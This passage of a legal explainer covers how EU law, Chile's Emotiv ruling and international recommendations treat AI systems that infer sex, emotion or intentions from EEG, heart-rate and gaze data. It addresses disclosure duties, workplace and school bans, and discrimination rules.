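The company must also tell wearers that it is categorising them. In its final guidelines on transparency, the European Commission (2026) confirms that this duty covers age or gender classification from biometric data, whether or not the system is high-risk. The company must give clear notice by the time the wearer is first exposed to the system. The duty also applies to stored recordings, so a meditation app could not run a sex classifier on its archive without telling the people recorded. The AI Act does not require the notice to explain why the company wants to know someone's sex, but the GDPR does.

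The Act's definition of categorisation excludes a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. A sleep app may need the wearer's sex to interpret their EEG, but its developer would find it hard to argue that inferring it is strictly necessary if the app could ask the wearer.

The duty probably does not cover a depression model that uses sex as a shortcut, because nobody designed it to assign people to a sex. The 2026 amendments may make such shortcuts easier to find. Article 4a lets providers and deployers of any AI system process special-category data, such as diagnoses, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct harmful bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. Providers and deployers must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. They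 may not share the sensitive data and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. They do not need Article 4a to process sex labels, because sex is not a special category.

### An app that infers emotion from gaze

A virtual-reality game that adapts to the player's mood is legal in the EU, but the company running it must tell players that it infers their emotions. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives a wearable that infers mood as an example of a product covered by this duty. From December 2027, newly launched games of this kind will normally also have to meet the high-risk requirements, which include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. The draft guidelines treat smartwatches that detect feelings from heart rate the same way, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. These rules depend on what the system is for, so they apply even if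 its emotion model works badly.

At work, the same software is generally illegal. The ban protects employees, contractors, trainees and job applicants, but not customers. Subject to the other rules, a shop could therefore use gaze to infer whether its customers were annoyed, but not its staff. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that manufacturers already track workers' eyes to study visual attention, for purposes such as training. Recording where a worker looks would count as emotion recognition only if it were used to infer an emotion, such as boredom.

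The Commission makes a similar distinction for schools and universities. A university may use eye tracking in an online exam to check whether a student is looking at unauthorised material, but not to detect anxiety. Inferring students' interest and attention is also prohibited, which is a problem for any company selling "focus" headsets to schools. A person learning a language at home may use an app that infers emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it.

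The exceptions are narrow. Medical use means treatment with a certified medical device, and the Commission excludes general monitoring of stress, burnout or depression at work. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer could detect poor concentration in someone operating dangerous machinery but could not use the result to judge their performance. Fatigue counts as a physical state, so a system that only detects tired drivers falls outside the ban. Employers may also use emotion recognition for personal training if the results are not shared with human resources and cannot affect the person's job.

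The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* says it is unclear whether the ban covers software that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting-transcription tool. In the Commission's exam example, eye tracking becomes illegal once the software also detects anxiety, which suggests that the ban does cover secondary functions.

The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring "intentions". Read literally, this could cover a headset that uses gaze to predict which button the wearer is about to press, though legislators probably did not have this use in mind. The Act excludes the mere detection of obvious movements, but it is not clear that this exclusion covers a prediction made before the movement.

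### Prices and services

EU equal-treatment law applies however a seller learned the customer's sex. Directive 2004/113 prohibits sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services to the public, so a shop that charged women more because an EEG model had labelled them female would generally break the law. The directive allows services, such as women's shelters, to be provided exclusively or primarily to one sex if this is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. US federal law has no equivalent to the directive for ordinary shops.

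An exception used to let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on actuarial data. The Court of Justice struck it down in 2011, and since 21 December 2012 insurers have had to offer new customers the same premiums regardless of sex. Directive 2006/54 covers sex discrimination in jobs and pay.

Customers may struggle to prove that an inference affected their price. Online sellers must disclose when they have personalised a price by automated means, but this rule does not require them to reveal which data they used. A customer could use the GDPR to request any stored label, then present it as evidence of discrimination. Once there are enough facts to presume discrimination, the seller must prove there was none.

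The directive bans less favourable treatment "on grounds of sex", and this wording does not obviously require the seller to be right about the customer's sex. A man whom a model mislabelled as female might therefore be able to bring a claim, though the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on such a case.

The directive does not cover the content of advertising. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from targeting advertisements through profiling based on special-category data, but sex is not in that category. A platform could therefore show different advertisements to users it believes are women, if it complies with the GDPR and with the AI Act's duty to inform.

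Sexual orientation has nearly the opposite combination of protections:

| EU protection | Sex | Sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Special category under the GDPR | No | Yes |
| Ban on inferring it from biometric data | No | Yes |
| Ban on discrimination at work | Yes | Yes |
| General ban on discrimination in goods and services | Yes | No, though many countries have their own |

EU law mainly restricts what a company does with information about a person's sex, but for sexual orientation it is also meant to stop the company from obtaining the information.

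### Chile's ruling against Emotiv

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Privacy Laws & Business' *What's on your mind?* describes Chile as the first country to legislate directly on neural data.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, bought an Emotiv Insight headset and used it with a free account. He could not export his recordings without a paid licence. He sued, arguing that Emotiv stored his brain data in its cloud and could keep using it for research after he closed his account. The company replied that he had accepted its terms and that its research used anonymised data.

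A lower court rejected the claim, but the Supreme Court ruled for Girardi on 9 August 2023. It held that agreeing to use a product does not amount to consenting to research, and it did not accept anonymisation as a substitute for consent to research. It ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the headset and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

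This goes further than the GDPR, which stops applying once data is truly anonymous. Under the Chilean court's reasoning, a company would need specific consent to use even nameless recordings for research, which could include training a sex classifier. But the case did not involve inferring sex, and Chilean judgments formally bind only the parties. Chile passed a broader data-protection law in 2024, which was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. Its list of sensitive data includes biometric data and gender identity, but not sex.

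### International recommendations

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. They recommended that governments protect mental privacy, require explicit consent and transparency, and guard against the use of neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. They also advised against non-therapeutic use by children and adolescents. The Recommendation covers brain signals and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements.

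UNESCO's recommendation is not binding. Member states must submit it to their national authorities and report on what they do, but they need not pass any law, and a headset wearer cannot sue a company for ignoring it. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in 2019 that is also not binding. The Council of Europe calls the OECD recommendation the first international standard in the field.

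The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, is preparing guidelines on neural data. The guidelines interpret Convention 108, a binding data-protection treaty, and its modernised version, but would not create a new treaty. They were still a draft in February 2026 (Council of Europe, *Projet de lignes directrices sur la protection des données*, 2026).

heise online's *No to black mirror fantasies* describes a report by the Berlin Group, an international working group of data-protection authorities. UNESCO and the Council of Europe hold that processing neural data always requires explicit consent, but the Berlin Group considers consent difficult to obtain and not always appropriate. An employee may not feel free to refuse, for example. The group also argues that consent cannot justify processing that violates human dignity, which could include some forms of profiling.

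Ana Brian-Nougrères, the UN special rapporteur on privacy, wants the law to treat neural data as its own special category, according to Digital Watch's *Main Topic 2*. If the EU did this, a company would normally need explicit consent to infer sex from EEG, even though sex itself would remain ordinary data. The company could still infer sex from gaze under the GDPR's ordinary rules, unless the new category also included eye movements.
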